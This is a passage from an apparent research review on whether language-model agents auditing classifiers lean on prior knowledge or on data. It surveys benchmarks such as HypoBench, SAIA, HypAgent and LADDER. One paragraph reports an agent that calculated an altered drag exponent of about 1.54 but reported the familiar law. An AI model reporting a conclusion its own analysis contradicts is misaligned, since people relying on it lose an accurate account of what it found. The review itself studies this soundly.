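If a language model relied on its examples, swapping their labels should make its hypotheses much less accurate. A hypothesis that describes healthy lungs as the sign of pneumonia would be wrong about as often as a good hypothesis is right. With correct labels, direct prompting produced hypotheses that were 62.7% accurate on average, so hypotheses that fully followed the flipped labels should have been about 37.3% accurate. The hypotheses produced from flipped labels were 60.0% accurate, a drop of 2.8 points, or about 11% of the expected 25.4.

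That figure comes from prompts that listed the examples in two groups. When the prompts instead labeled each example individually, accuracy fell only from 62.8% to 61.9%. Using random labels or showing examples from only one group also changed the results little.

Hotel reviews were a partial exception. Flipping the labels reduced the best hypothesis's accuracy by about 4.5 points and, in a separate analysis, changed nearly half the predictions. Without hypotheses, GPT-4o was also weakest on this task, telling genuine reviews from fake ones only 51.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Examples may have more influence where the prior is weak, but the drop in accuracy almost disappeared when each example had its own label.

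In a smaller experiment, Liu, Yu and He gave GPT-4o six supposedly positive texts, up to five of which were actually negative, and asked it to write a hypothesis and list the examples that supported it. Over 50 repetitions, GPT-4o consistently left out the negative texts. When five of the six were negative, it typically cited only the one positive text. It had evidently processed the examples, since it could tell which ones did not fit its usual idea of positive sentiment, but it discarded those examples and kept the idea.

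Discarding the examples with flipped labels may have been sensible. A radiologist who sees five healthy X-rays labelled "pneumonia" would suspect a labelling error before doubting what they know about the disease. In an audit, the labels record which pictures the classifier got wrong, so there is less reason to doubt them. An auditor that expects failures in poor light and discards every failure in good light would ignore the evidence it most needs to correct that expectation. The flipped-label experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would do this, because the prompts named categories with well-known meanings.

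### What equal accuracy can show

Two completely different sets of hypotheses can have the same accuracy. For example, two rules that are each right on 64% of cases could disagree on up to 72% of cases, because the 36% that each gets wrong need not overlap. The examples could therefore have changed what GPT-4o proposed without changing the accuracy of its hypotheses.

The printed hypotheses suggest that this happened only sometimes. For hotel reviews, GPT-4o gave almost the same answer with and without examples, that truthful reviews mention both good and bad points. For unhealthy comments, it named personal attacks both times. For Reddit posts, it suggested surprise endings without examples and wordplay with them. The two pneumonia hypotheses involved different X-ray signs, but both are in the textbooks. None of the five hypotheses written with examples seems to depend on how the data was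 collected. A better test, which nobody ran, would have people sort all the hypotheses into stock and dataset-specific causes without knowing which prompt produced them.

The scoring method could also have obscured a difference, because GPT-4o knew the task when it applied the hypotheses and could use its own knowledge to make up for a vague one. The researchers checked this by removing the task from the scoring prompt. The overall averages remained close, but the best pneumonia hypothesis scored 80.8% with examples and 75.6% without, while the best hallucination hypothesis scored 57.5% with examples and 63.1% without. Examples may therefore have helped on pneumonia and hurt on hallucination, which the overall averages don't show.

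The choice of tasks also favours the prior. Liu, Yu and He chose widely studied problems and limit their main conclusion to tasks on which language models have had plenty of relevant training. Textbooks describe the signs of pneumonia, so a model trained on them can list those signs without seeing 30 X-rays, but no textbook explains why a particular pneumonia classifier fails. To check that GPT-4o really followed the hypotheses, the researchers gave it some deliberately irrelevant ones, including one that a bright top-left corner indicates pneumonia. It scored 50.0%, as they expected. But a mark in the corner can be a real clue, like the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, and an auditor that relied on medical knowledge would have no reason to suggest it.

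### HypoBench

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, report results that seem to contradict these, but their comparison does not show what happens when a model writes hypotheses without data. Their benchmark has 194 datasets from 12 subject areas, seven real and five synthetic, and they conclude that methods using data beat "zero-shot and few-shot inference". In their study, zero-shot inference means that the language model classifies each case directly, without writing any hypotheses. Few-shot inference is the same with some labelled examples in the prompt.

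The benchmark includes a zero-shot generation condition, which withholds the examples. The table shows accuracy on the real tasks, measured on test data from a different source or period than the examples.

| What the model uses | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only, no hypotheses | 61.8% | 60.1% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| Labelled examples, no hypotheses | 65.7% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 66.9% |
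| Hypotheses written without examples | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Hypotheses from direct prompting with examples | 66.1% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| Hypotheses from HypoGeniC | 71.2% | 77.8% | 72.3% | 70.0% |

Adding examples to direct prompting improved Qwen's hypotheses by 11.1 points, Llama's by 5.4 and GPT-4o-mini's by 3.7, but made DeepSeek's slightly worse. HypoGeniC improved on the hypotheses written without data by 7.1 to 14.4 points. HypoGeniC averages 72.8% and few-shot inference 68.5%, but direct prompting with examples averages only 67.6%, so Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that all the data-driven methods outperform few-shot inference.

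They also had GPT-4o rate the hypotheses for novelty, giving it a summary of published findings for comparison. The average rating was about 2.3 out of 5 without data, 2.6 for direct prompting with examples and 2.8 for iterative refinement. This is the opposite of what Liu, Yu and He found. Hypotheses based only on published papers were rated least novel, at about 2.1, and most plausible. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgments, but they are what we would expect if data led models to less familiar ideas and the literature led them to more familiar ones.

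Even the best hypotheses missed something in the data. They reached 76.0% on new cases from the same source, while a small Llama model that the researchers trained directly on each dataset reached 84.7%. On cases from other sources, the trained model fell to 77.3% and the hypotheses reached 78.0%. The trained model may have learned patterns peculiar to each source that the hypotheses did not include, much as a classifier might learn a copyright tag. It may also have combined many weak clues that are hard to put into words.

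### When the true rule is known

In the synthetic datasets, the researchers chose the rule that determines each label, for example that students with an A in mathematics are admitted to college. They could then measure how much of the rule a method recovered:

discovery rate = (share of true features found) × (correctness of the relationships for those features)

A language model judged both parts and agreed fairly well with human annotators. HypoGeniC with DeepSeek recovered 93.8% when there was one relevant feature, no noise and no distractions. The best model recovered only 38.8% when the rule combined conditions four levels deep.

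Without examples, models found 49% to 71% of the relevant features on average across the synthetic datasets, but they were much worse at guessing how those features affected the outcome, so their discovery rates were only 14% to 24%. Direct prompting with examples raised the discovery rate to about 30%, and HypoGeniC raised it to 41% to 46%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a similar weakness when it received a whole dataset at once. On a selection of these datasets, it found 99% of the features but scored only 52% on how they affected the outcome.

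This is partly encouraging for audits, because an auditor that names a relevant feature but gets its effect backwards can still be useful. Testing the classifier will reveal the direction. However, the features in these datasets, such as grades and recommendation letters, are mostly ones anyone would think of, so a high score for finding them does not show that a model would notice something less obvious, such as a chest drain.

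Liu and colleagues also reversed the college admission rules, so that students with an F in mathematics were admitted instead of those with an A. For simple rules, every model except GPT-4o-mini still found the true rule. For more complicated ones, average discovery rates were below 15% for all four models, and Qwen's rate fell to zero when the data included many irrelevant features. Contradicting the models' expectations therefore lowered performance, mainly on problems that were already difficult. DeepSeek, which reasons before answering, did best on the harder reversed rules.

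The reversal experiment shows that examples can overturn a wrong expectation about a familiar feature, which is probably easier than getting a model to propose an unfamiliar one. A reversed rule such as "students with an F are admitted" uses an obvious feature in an unexpected direction, whereas most dataset-specific causes, such as a classifier looking for a copyright tag, involve a feature that the auditor may never have considered.

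### How far the two studies disagree

Liu, Yu and He disagree with HypoBench less than it appears. They also found that classifying with a hypothesis beats classifying without one, by 4 to 22 points for the best hypothesis on each task. They claim that the model can write that hypothesis without examples, which HypoBench's main comparison does not test.

The two studies differ on how much examples help models write hypotheses. With direct prompting, examples changed accuracy by about a point or less in Liu, Yu and He's study, but improved it by almost five points on average in HypoBench. The studies differ more on HypoGeniC, partly because Liu, Yu and He's version without examples still used scores from labelled data, while HypoBench's zero-shot generation uses no data. But this can't explain the whole difference, because in Liu, Yu and He's study even hypotheses written with no data (68.62%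 for the best one) did slightly better than those from HypoGeniC with examples (67.18%).

The amount of data probably matters. HypoBench's version of HypoGeniC learned from 200 examples and kept 20 hypotheses, while the version in Liu, Yu and He's study used 50 examples and kept five. The tasks probably matter more, because data had more to add where general knowledge gave little help. In Liu, Yu and He's study, GPT-4o averaged 58.3% without hypotheses and 68.6% with the best hypothesis it had written from general knowledge. On HypoBench's real tasks, which include predicting retweets and clicks on headlines, hypotheses written without examples barely improved on having none.

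Explaining a classifier's errors could resemble either situation. If the classifier fails in low light, an auditor's general knowledge will probably suffice and examples will add little. If it relies on something peculiar to the dataset, the auditor will need examples, and HypoBench suggests that a method that repeatedly returns to the mistakes will use those examples better than a single prompt. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that examples change hypotheses most when the model's prior knowledge is little help and the method makes the model revisit cases that its current hypotheses get wrong.

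### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment in full with the reasoning models of 2026, but related experiments show that prior knowledge can still override evidence. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory images and measurements. Two language models assigned a main cause to each of 19,595 wrong answers, and experts reviewed the assignments. In the median model, 21.5% of errors were attributed to prior knowledge overriding the evidence, the second most common cause after misreading the image (33.4%).

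The share was similar in the newest models, at 22.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 22.9% for Gemini 4 Argon, but these models made fewer errors in total. Gemini 4 Argon got 45% of the questions wrong, so errors of this kind affected about 10% of its answers. Intern-S2, a model specialized for science, got 67% wrong, and errors of this kind affected about 28% of its answers. Three of the four science models had shares of around 40%. This could mean that extra training on a subject strengthens expectations about it, but these models differ from the others in many other ways.

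These figures cover only cases where prior knowledge led to a wrong answer. To see how often models could answer correctly without the evidence, Han and colleagues removed the images. Average accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%, so the models still gave more than half as many correct answers as they had with the images. Some of these were probably guessed from the options or inferred from the text. The models pointed out that an image was missing and declined to answer only 9.2% of the time, but GPT-6 Astra did so 48.0% of the time.

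Other experiments show that examples can overcome a prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures that conflict with the answer they normally favour. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, and the larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. For text, the evidence on flipped labels is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small language models can't learn to swap the meanings of labels, but *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that a model with 8 billion parameters learned the swap on tasks with two labels when it reasoned step by step. In these experiments the models chose answers, which is easier than writing a new hypothesis.

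How much evidence should it take to give up a familiar explanation? Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, uses the standard rule from probability theory:

log (odds of the unfamiliar explanation after the data) = log (how much better it predicts the data) + log (its odds before the data)

Suppose an auditor initially considers a stock cause 99 times as likely as a dataset-specific one, and each failure it sees is 1.5 times as likely under the dataset-specific cause. Twelve independent failures would make the dataset-specific cause the more likely one, since 1.5^12 is about 130. An ideal auditor with 30 examples would therefore abandon even a strongly favoured stock cause, provided it had thought of the alternative.

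An agent can reach an unfamiliar answer in its own calculations and still report the familiar one. Chauhan had an agent built on Claude Code infer physical laws from data in simulated worlds where the laws were slightly altered. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. In one run, the agent calculated an exponent of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law, in which the exponent is 1, because it was simpler. The familiar law still predicted new data well enough to pass the test. When the altered law was gravity, however, the agent found the correct exponent in four of five runs. The study is unfinished and has almost no results for unaltered laws, so it can't show that familiarity caused the failures.

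Giving up a familiar idea may also be easier than replacing it. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) placed agents in a simulated universe with a false official doctrine. In one set of conditions, every agent with complete evidence against the doctrine rejected it, but no agent with complete evidence for a hidden label or a new set of variables stated it. Few agents gathered complete evidence of any kind, so these results come from small samples.

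*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the experiments on withheld and flipped examples. Zhang and Li gave agents multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells, then edited the data files so that the evidence for the correct answer was missing or pointed to a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked. On 18 questions, agents using Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% with no data.

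Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. By this measure, accuracy was 41%. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left". This method avoids the main weakness of comparing average accuracy because it tests whether each answer depends on the data.

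Hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93% on ten of the questions. The data were equally informative, but the agents could no longer recall what each gene usually does. An engineer could try something similar by showing an auditor two groups of pictures without revealing that one contains a classifier's errors. The auditor would still recognize an ant, but would have less reason to think of poor lighting and might mention the flowers.

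## Agents searching for planted causes

An engineer who finds that a classifier fails in poor light can't be sure that it has no other problem. When experimenters plant a cause, such as the snow in the background of Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf photos, they know the right answer and can check whether an agent finds it. But they also choose the cause, so an agent may do well because it proposes the same causes that they would think of.

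### How SAIA's test classifiers work

Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers to test SAIA, the agent whose prompt lists four categories of bias. The classifiers cover 18 types of reliance: five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups and the object's state, such as whether an umbrella is open or a vase holds flowers.

Each classifier combines two existing models. One detects the object and gives a confidence score, O(x), for picture x. The other checks whether the picture has the planted attribute. The final score is

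O(x), if the object and the attribute are both present

(1 − α) × O(x), if the object is present without the attribute

If there is no object, the score is a low random number. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the classifier relies on the attribute. The paper describes α inconsistently, but it treats 0.9 as strong reliance and 0.5 as weaker, which fits this formula. Suppose an apron detector favours women and its first model gives a picture of a man in an apron a score of 0.80. The final score is 0.08 if α is 0.9 and 0.40 if α is 0.5.

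This design provides an exact right answer, but it limits which causes the experimenters can plant. For most attributes, the second model works from a short phrase such as "a red bus", so it could not check for causes that are hard to name, such as the faint differences between hospitals' X-rays.

### Reflection against repeated attempts

After SAIA runs its experiments and reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives all 20 pictures with their scores, along with ten real pictures that scored high, and begins another round. In one case, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector favoured educational settings, but changed its explanation because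 pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest. SAIA can run ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

The main measure of success, the predictiveness score, uses a similar test:

predictiveness = (pictures that score high or low as predicted) / 20

Guessing would give about 50%. Average scores rose over the rounds and approached the score of a correct description written by the researchers.

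Some of that rise would happen even if reflection were useless, because an agent that keeps trying until something passes tends to end with a better answer than its first one. Li and colleagues therefore ran ten independent agents with the same tools and language model but no reflection, and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA still did better, although it usually ran far fewer than ten rounds. This suggests that, unlike repeated sampling, showing an agent where its explanation failed changes what it proposes next.

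SAIA's advantage was modest by another measure, in which GPT-4 compared the agents' descriptions with the true one and chose the closer match. When reliance was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over each alternative 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. This comparison matters because a description can predict scores without naming the cause. For example, "benches near water" would predict the scores of a detector that relies on beaches fairly well.

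Li and colleagues also report that SAIA's hypotheses about a single classifier were less alike, on average, than the true descriptions of all 130 classifiers, which they take as a sign that SAIA explores widely. But the true descriptions cover only a few kinds of attribute, so the comparison does not show that SAIA considered any other kinds.

### Aprons on women and aprons on men

The benchmark comes closest to testing bias toward familiar causes with its classifiers for gender and age. Thirty classifiers follow common associations, such as an apron detector that favours women, a tie detector that favours men and a glasses detector that favours older people. Another 30, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual, reverse these associations, so that the apron detector favours men.

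SAIA's explanations had lower predictiveness scores for the reversed classifiers, but the scores rose with reflection at both strengths of reliance. Li and colleagues present this rise as evidence that SAIA can discover surprising patterns "rather than simply mirroring familiar dataset biases". They also say the language model's inherited priors probably explain the lower scores. Both could be true, since an agent can start with a wrong expectation and later correct it. But the lower scores are weak evidence about priors, because other parts of the system could also produce them.

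The image generator may well have lowered the score, even if the language model proposed exactly the right cause. Li and colleagues found that the generator almost always drew a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie". If it also drew men in three of the ten pictures that were supposed to show women in ties, even a perfect description of the reversed tie detector would probably score only 85%.

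The generator's effect on the search is less clear. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested SAIA on an ordinary tie detector, which favours men. They varied how often "a person" in the image prompts became "a man" or "a woman". SAIA found the cause at all five ratios but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. This is probably because when every picture shows a man, SAIA cannot see that women would score lower. A generator that favours common combinations can therefore slow the search for an expected cause too.

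Real photographs may also be harder to use for the reversed cases. SAIA looks at the ImageNet pictures that score highest, and ImageNet may contain few women in ties or men with hair dryers. The models that detect objects and predict gender may also make more mistakes on unusual combinations.

The researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by scoring the correct description separately for the ordinary and reversed classifiers. If it also scored lower for the reversed ones, the pictures or detectors would account for at least part of the gap. To measure the effect of the language model's prior, they would need to check how soon SAIA first proposed gender or age for each classifier, and which direction it predicted.

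Even a clean result would support only a narrow conclusion, because the reversed classifiers, like HypoBench's reversed admission rules, change only the direction of a familiar cause. An agent that compares men and women in aprons will see which group scores higher, whatever it expected. SAIA's prompt also names gender and age.

Seven of the classifiers rely on an object's state, which is closer to an unfamiliar cause. One, for example, recognizes clocks better when they are analogue. SAIA's average score on this group also rose with reflection. But an analogue dial is a plainly visible part of the clock, so a person describing the pictures would probably mention it.

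### When a classifier has two causes

A real classifier can rely on several attributes at once. Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers with two planted attributes each. Five give a full score only when both attributes are present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach. The other five need only one, so a wooden bench in a city or a metal bench on a beach gets a full score. The table compares SAIA with an agent that does not reflect.

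| Classifier needs | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Both attributes | Without reflection | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Either attribute | Without reflection | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Each row covers only five classifiers, so each classifier accounts for 20 percentage points. The difference between 80% and 0% is still large enough to suggest that reflection helps when both attributes matter.

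Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the "either" classifiers because it stopped after finding one attribute. That could explain the one classifier for which it found exactly one, but not the three for which it found neither. For the classifier of wooden or beach benches, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings, traits that often go with wood.

Changing one attribute at a time can also fail on these classifiers. Suppose an agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach. If it changes the wood to metal, the beach keeps the score high. If it instead moves the wooden bench to a city, the wood keeps the score high. The agent could wrongly conclude that neither attribute matters. If the classifier needed both attributes, either edit would lower the score.

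Stopping early is still a serious risk when one cause is familiar and the other is not. Suppose a bench detector gives a full score for either a beach or a copyright tag. An agent that proposes "beach" will compare generated pictures of benches on beaches with generated pictures of benches elsewhere. Generated pictures rarely carry copyright tags, so the two groups' scores will separate cleanly and the agent will stop searching. If the second cause were wood, some of the benches elsewhere would score high, and the agent would have a reason to continue.

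The order of proposals makes this worse. If an agent proposes causes independently and stops as soon as it names either of two real ones, the chance that it names the odd one first is

P(odd cause first) = s_odd / (s_odd + s_familiar)

Here s is the chance of naming each cause on a single draw. With the figures from the earlier invented example, 0.5% for a dataset-specific cause and 20% for a stock cause, the agent would name the dataset-specific cause first about 2.4% of the time. What the agent reported would usually be correct, but it would leave out the cause the engineer was least likely to find alone.

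### Removing what the agent has already explained

One remedy is to find one cause, remove its effect from the data, and then keep searching. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests this with an agent, HypAgent. The agent works with tables rather than images, and it explains an outcome, such as whether a customer stops buying, rather than a classifier's errors. The problem is similar because several causes operate at once and nobody tells the agent how many.

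The paper's benchmark, OpenHypBench, has 15 tables with 351 planted causes. Each table has 53 to 65 columns and between one and ten million rows. The researchers took the column names and typical values from real datasets, then generated new rows from a causal model hidden from the agents. To check a proposed cause, they change the relevant variable in the hidden model and measure the effect on the outcome. A proposal normally has to correctly state the effect's direction, the conditions under which it applies, and its size to within 10%.

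HypAgent works in rounds. It first fits a simple model that predicts the outcome from the variables in the causes it has accepted so far, and subtracts the prediction:

remaining signal = outcome − prediction from accepted causes

A language model then proposes six variables that might explain what remains. HypAgent measures how much of the variation each one accounts for and drops any below 2%. It investigates the strongest by writing code to look for thresholds, subgroups and interactions, then accepts or rejects the resulting hypothesis. It repeats this process until none of the six candidates reaches 2%.

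HypAgent's precision, the share of its distinct proposals that were correct, was 0.47. Its recall, the share of planted causes it found, was 0.51. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for Claude Code, the next-best method. All the methods that used a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference came from how they searched.

Without the subtraction step, HypAgent's F1 fell by 0.13, to about the level of Claude Code, and it produced 68.8% more duplicates as it kept returning to strong causes. An image auditor could similarly set aside every picture that an accepted cause explains. Removing the beach pictures, for example, would make the copyright tag easier to notice in the bench pictures that still score high.

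Some rare causes would fail HypAgent's 2% rule even after subtraction. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of all pictures but on 60% of those with a certain tag, and the tag appears on 1% of pictures. The tag triples the error rate but accounts for only about 1% of the variation in errors, so it would fail the rule. If the agent first removed a lighting effect that explained a tenth of the variation, the tag's share would rise only to about 1.1%. The tag might then be the strongest cause left, but it would still fail unless the threshold were lower.

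AutoDiscovery, one of the other methods, gives priority to findings that the language model did not expect, which might counter the bias toward familiar causes more directly. Its F1 was only 0.27, and *Searching for What Matters* suggests that it may have pursued unexpected associations and neglected real causes that were unsurprising. The benchmark put such a method at a disadvantage, however, because its creators wanted the planted causes to be plausible.

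### Misses after the right variable surfaced

HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 planted causes. In 119 of these cases, it had found a relevant variable but got the form of the relationship wrong (87) or the size of the effect wrong (32). It missed the variable altogether in only 53, or about 15% of all the planted causes. *Searching for What Matters* concludes that describing causes correctly is a bigger obstacle than finding the variables. Removing the detailed investigation step lowered F1 by 0.34, more than any other change.

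This is good evidence that not every search fails because the auditor proposes too narrow a range of causes. For example, an auditor might suggest lighting but fail to discover that the classifier fails only on backlit faces, and a wider range of proposals would not fix that.

But the 15% figure probably understates how often an image auditor would fail to propose the right cause. HypAgent received a list of every column in the table, whereas an image auditor gets no list that includes "copyright tag" and "blue padding". In a separate experiment, HypAgent's F1 also fell from 0.61 with 50 variables to 0.45 with 100, and a photograph has far more than 100 describable features.

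The planted causes may also have been unusually easy for a language model to guess. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed them from the column names without seeing any rows, and was told to keep them plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find them. A language model that saw only summaries and 1,000 rows, and could not run any analysis, recovered 33% of them. If the causes had come from accidents of data collection, the agent might have failed more often because it never considered the right variable.

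### Tests that can't prove a hypothesis wrong

An agent that runs the wrong tests can also get the general idea right but misjudge how far it applies. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) study this with a guessing game based on a classic psychology experiment. A language model sees three items that fit a hidden rule, such as three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". It proposes further sets of three, learns whether each fits, and has 20 turns to name the rule.

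The examples suggest a rule that is too narrow. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests more vertebrates will find that they all fit the true rule, "animals." It has to test something its guess excludes, such as an insect, to discover the mistake.

Across 12 models that played 100 games each, those that more often tested examples they expected to fit won less often (correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat, the most successful model, won 75% of its games and used these confirming tests 27% of the time. The best model without extended reasoning won 41%. In an audit, a model that suspects a classifier fails on night-time photographs could test hundreds of them and never learn that it fails on dark pictures of any kind. To find out, the model would need to test a picture such as a dim room at midday. SAIA has to run some tests of this kind because of its ten low-scoring pictures.

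The failed games also show that language models do not always favor familiar ideas. The hidden rules were ordinary categories, such as animals, food and plants, but the models sometimes proposed odd spelling rules, for example that every item has exactly three vowels. GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92% of the games it lost, and GLM-5 did so in 97.6%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that for most of the stronger models, these spelling rules were significantly more common in failed games. This does not show that the odd rules caused the failures, because a failed game lasts all 20 turns and so gives a model more chances to propose one. A model may also turn to spelling only after its sensible guesses have failed. Still, the results suggest that repeated contradiction can push a model away from obvious answers, and that the unusual answers it reaches may be no better.

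### Giving the auditor text about the errors

SAIA has to work out what its pictures have in common. LADDER, the system that Ghosh and colleagues applied to birds and medical scans, gives the language model sentences that already point to the difference. It places the classifier's internal representations of pictures in the same mathematical space as captions, then calculates

Δ = average of correctly classified pictures − average of misclassified pictures

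It retrieves the captions closest to Δ (200 of them for ordinary photographs), and a language model turns them into hypotheses without access to the pictures. Ghosh and colleagues also kept words such as "water", "gender", "tube" and "background" out of the prompt so that it would not reveal the answer.

One of their tests used a planted cause that nobody could guess from the task. They added a yellow box and a red box to photographs of birds from two groups of species. The yellow box was to the left of the red one in 95% of the training pictures for one group, while the boxes were placed randomly for the other. The trained classifier used the arrangement as a shortcut and did worse when it was absent.

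The language model's first hypothesis, the relative position of the red and yellow boxes, was correct. Its other four were small birds, overlapping boxes, the boxes' position relative to the bird, and birds on branches. The coloured boxes are a better test of unfamiliar causes than the reversed aprons, because nobody would guess them from general knowledge about birds.

However, GPT-4o had written the captions from the pictures, and they already described the boxes and their positions. The language model had to recognize the important detail in a list of sentences, not notice it in the pictures. If the captions had omitted the boxes, as VisDiff's captions omitted the icing on cupcakes, LADDER could not have found them.

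The Waterbirds results also suggest that the retrieved text influenced the proposals. For landbirds, the retrieved sentences included several about birds "in a bamboo forest", and the first hypothesis was a bamboo forest. Someone reasoning from the task would probably say "land" or "trees". Bamboo appears in the images because the dataset's creators pasted birds onto backgrounds from another photo collection. Ghosh and colleagues tried four language models from different developers, and all four frequently named bamboo forests. Shared general knowledge is an unlikely explanation, so the sentences probably mattered more than the choice of model.

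LADDER can also use other kinds of text. For a breast cancer classifier, Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the file information for correctly diagnosed patients, including age, scanner number and technical settings. One hypothesis concerned a setting that determines whether low pixel values appear black or white, and the classifier's accuracy differed by 10% between the two versions. This resembles the reversed images that Zech and colleagues found by hand at Mount Sinai, and an auditor given only the words "breast cancer" seems unlikely to think of it.

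The method can miss features that cause errors, because it retrieves features that are more common in the pictures the classifier gets right. LADDER reported that accuracy on ImageNet's ants was 69.8% with a yellow flower in the picture and 62.4% without. Kim and colleagues had found that flowers push a classifier from "ant" to "bee". Both results could be true if pictures with flowers tend to be close-ups, which LADDER also found to improve accuracy. But an engineer who saw only LADDER's result might think that flowers were harmless.

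### Shortcuts in text classifiers

In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model looks for shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers. The model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, so a program can check every example for it.

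The system keeps patterns that are statistically linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. To check whether the classifier uses a pattern, it has a language model edit each text to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, then measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. This check is needed because a pattern can be common in the data without affecting the classifier. For example, one combination of words made a label much more likely (odds ratio 10), but neither of the two classifiers relied on it.

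These two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence follows from another, using the MNLI dataset. The system selected ten patterns, and the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The patterns included negation and words shared between the two sentences, both well known to researchers.

Ravuru and Srivastava chose these classifiers because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use. That provides something close to a known answer, but it also makes the result ambiguous, because papers have described MNLI's shortcuts since 2018 and the language model may have reproduced them from its training data. Hiding the labels makes the ambiguity worse, because the input then shows that negation is common but not which answer it goes with. The model has to use general knowledge to judge whether the pattern is suspicious.

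General knowledge was useful on another dataset, of toxic and harmless online comments. The dataset's creators had marked eight groups of people often mentioned in comments. The system had no access to these markings, but its ten patterns picked out six of the groups. A simpler method ranked single words by their link to toxicity, and its top ten were all insults. Demographic groups are a familiar cause, so a preference for familiar causes may have helped here.

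Testing made the proposals more useful. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to rebalance the training data and measured accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. The average was 59.0% for the original classifier, 65.1% with untested suggestions from a language model, and 71.8% with the full system. Results also varied much more between runs with the untested suggestions.

The prompt required the language model to label each pattern as lexical, structural or relational. The system never used these labels. Ravuru and Srivastava report that including them made the patterns more varied in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Naming categories may therefore encourage variety rather than narrow a search when the categories are broad and describe the form of a cause. SAIA's list instead names particular causes, such as lighting and age.

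Writing every pattern as code also excludes some causes. A short true-or-false test can easily check the word count or look for a heading, but it can't capture a vague difference in topic or style. When the researchers applied the system to human preferences between chatbot answers, it produced 95 candidate patterns for one part of the data, and none passed the statistical tests. The answers may have contained no surface shortcut, or one that this kind of code could not express.

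## Ablations and the benchmarks that score them

Most auditing agents mix general knowledge with what they see in the data, so their scores can't show which of the two produced a correct hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues at Apple separated the two in GH-ESD, a system they first presented in December 2025 under the title *SliceLens* and later revised. It runs knowledge-driven and data-driven proposals side by side. The team also tested each kind alone in an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to measure what that part contributes. The knowledge-driven hypotheses scored about three times as high as the data-driven ones, which is probably the strongest published case for letting an auditor start from what it already knows.

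### Two sources of hypotheses

For the knowledge-driven proposals, a language model reads a short description of the task and lists reasons why a vision model might fail. Its prompt suggests several kinds of reason, including the object's attributes, the background, image quality and the camera. The language model also writes phrases for exploring each reason. It labels a phrase "search" if the system can look for it directly, as with "a white cat", and these phrases go straight to testing. It labels a phrase "cluster" if the phrase covers many possibilities, as with "cat colors".

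The data-driven proposals start from cluster phrases. A vision-language model describes regions of sampled pictures, one attribute at a time. A language model then extracts the attribute's values, discards duplicates and irrelevant words, and turns the rest into search phrases. For a bicycle detector, the attribute "bicycle occlusion" gives the search phrases "bicycle obscured by a car" and "bicycle obscured by a person".

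Both kinds of hypothesis go through the same test. A vision-language model answers yes or no to whether a region of a picture matches the phrase, and the system converts its scores for the two words into a confidence:

confidence = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

Here z is the score the model gives each word before it chooses one. If the scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the confidence is about 0.88. The system then takes the regions with fairly high confidence and fits straight lines to the error rate in several overlapping ranges. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest upward slope is large enough.

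In the bicycle example, "bicycle obscured by a person" passed, but "bicycle at night", a stock cause the language model had proposed, failed because errors became rarer as the match improved. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule separated good hypotheses from bad ones slightly better than a fixed cutoff on the error rate, with an F1 score 3.7% higher on average. But choosing the steepest of several slopes gives a false hypothesis several chances to pass by luck.

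### What the ablation measured

The team scored GH-ESD on its own benchmark, GESD, which contains 42 known error slices in more than 12,000 public photographs. Half concern object detection, where a model has to find objects and draw boxes around them, and half concern segmentation, where it has to trace their outlines. The score is Precision@10. For each true slice, the system ranks pictures by how well they match a hypothesis, and

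Precision@10 = (top ten pictures that belong to the true slice) / 10

Only the best-matching hypothesis counts for each true slice, and the final score is the average over all the slices.

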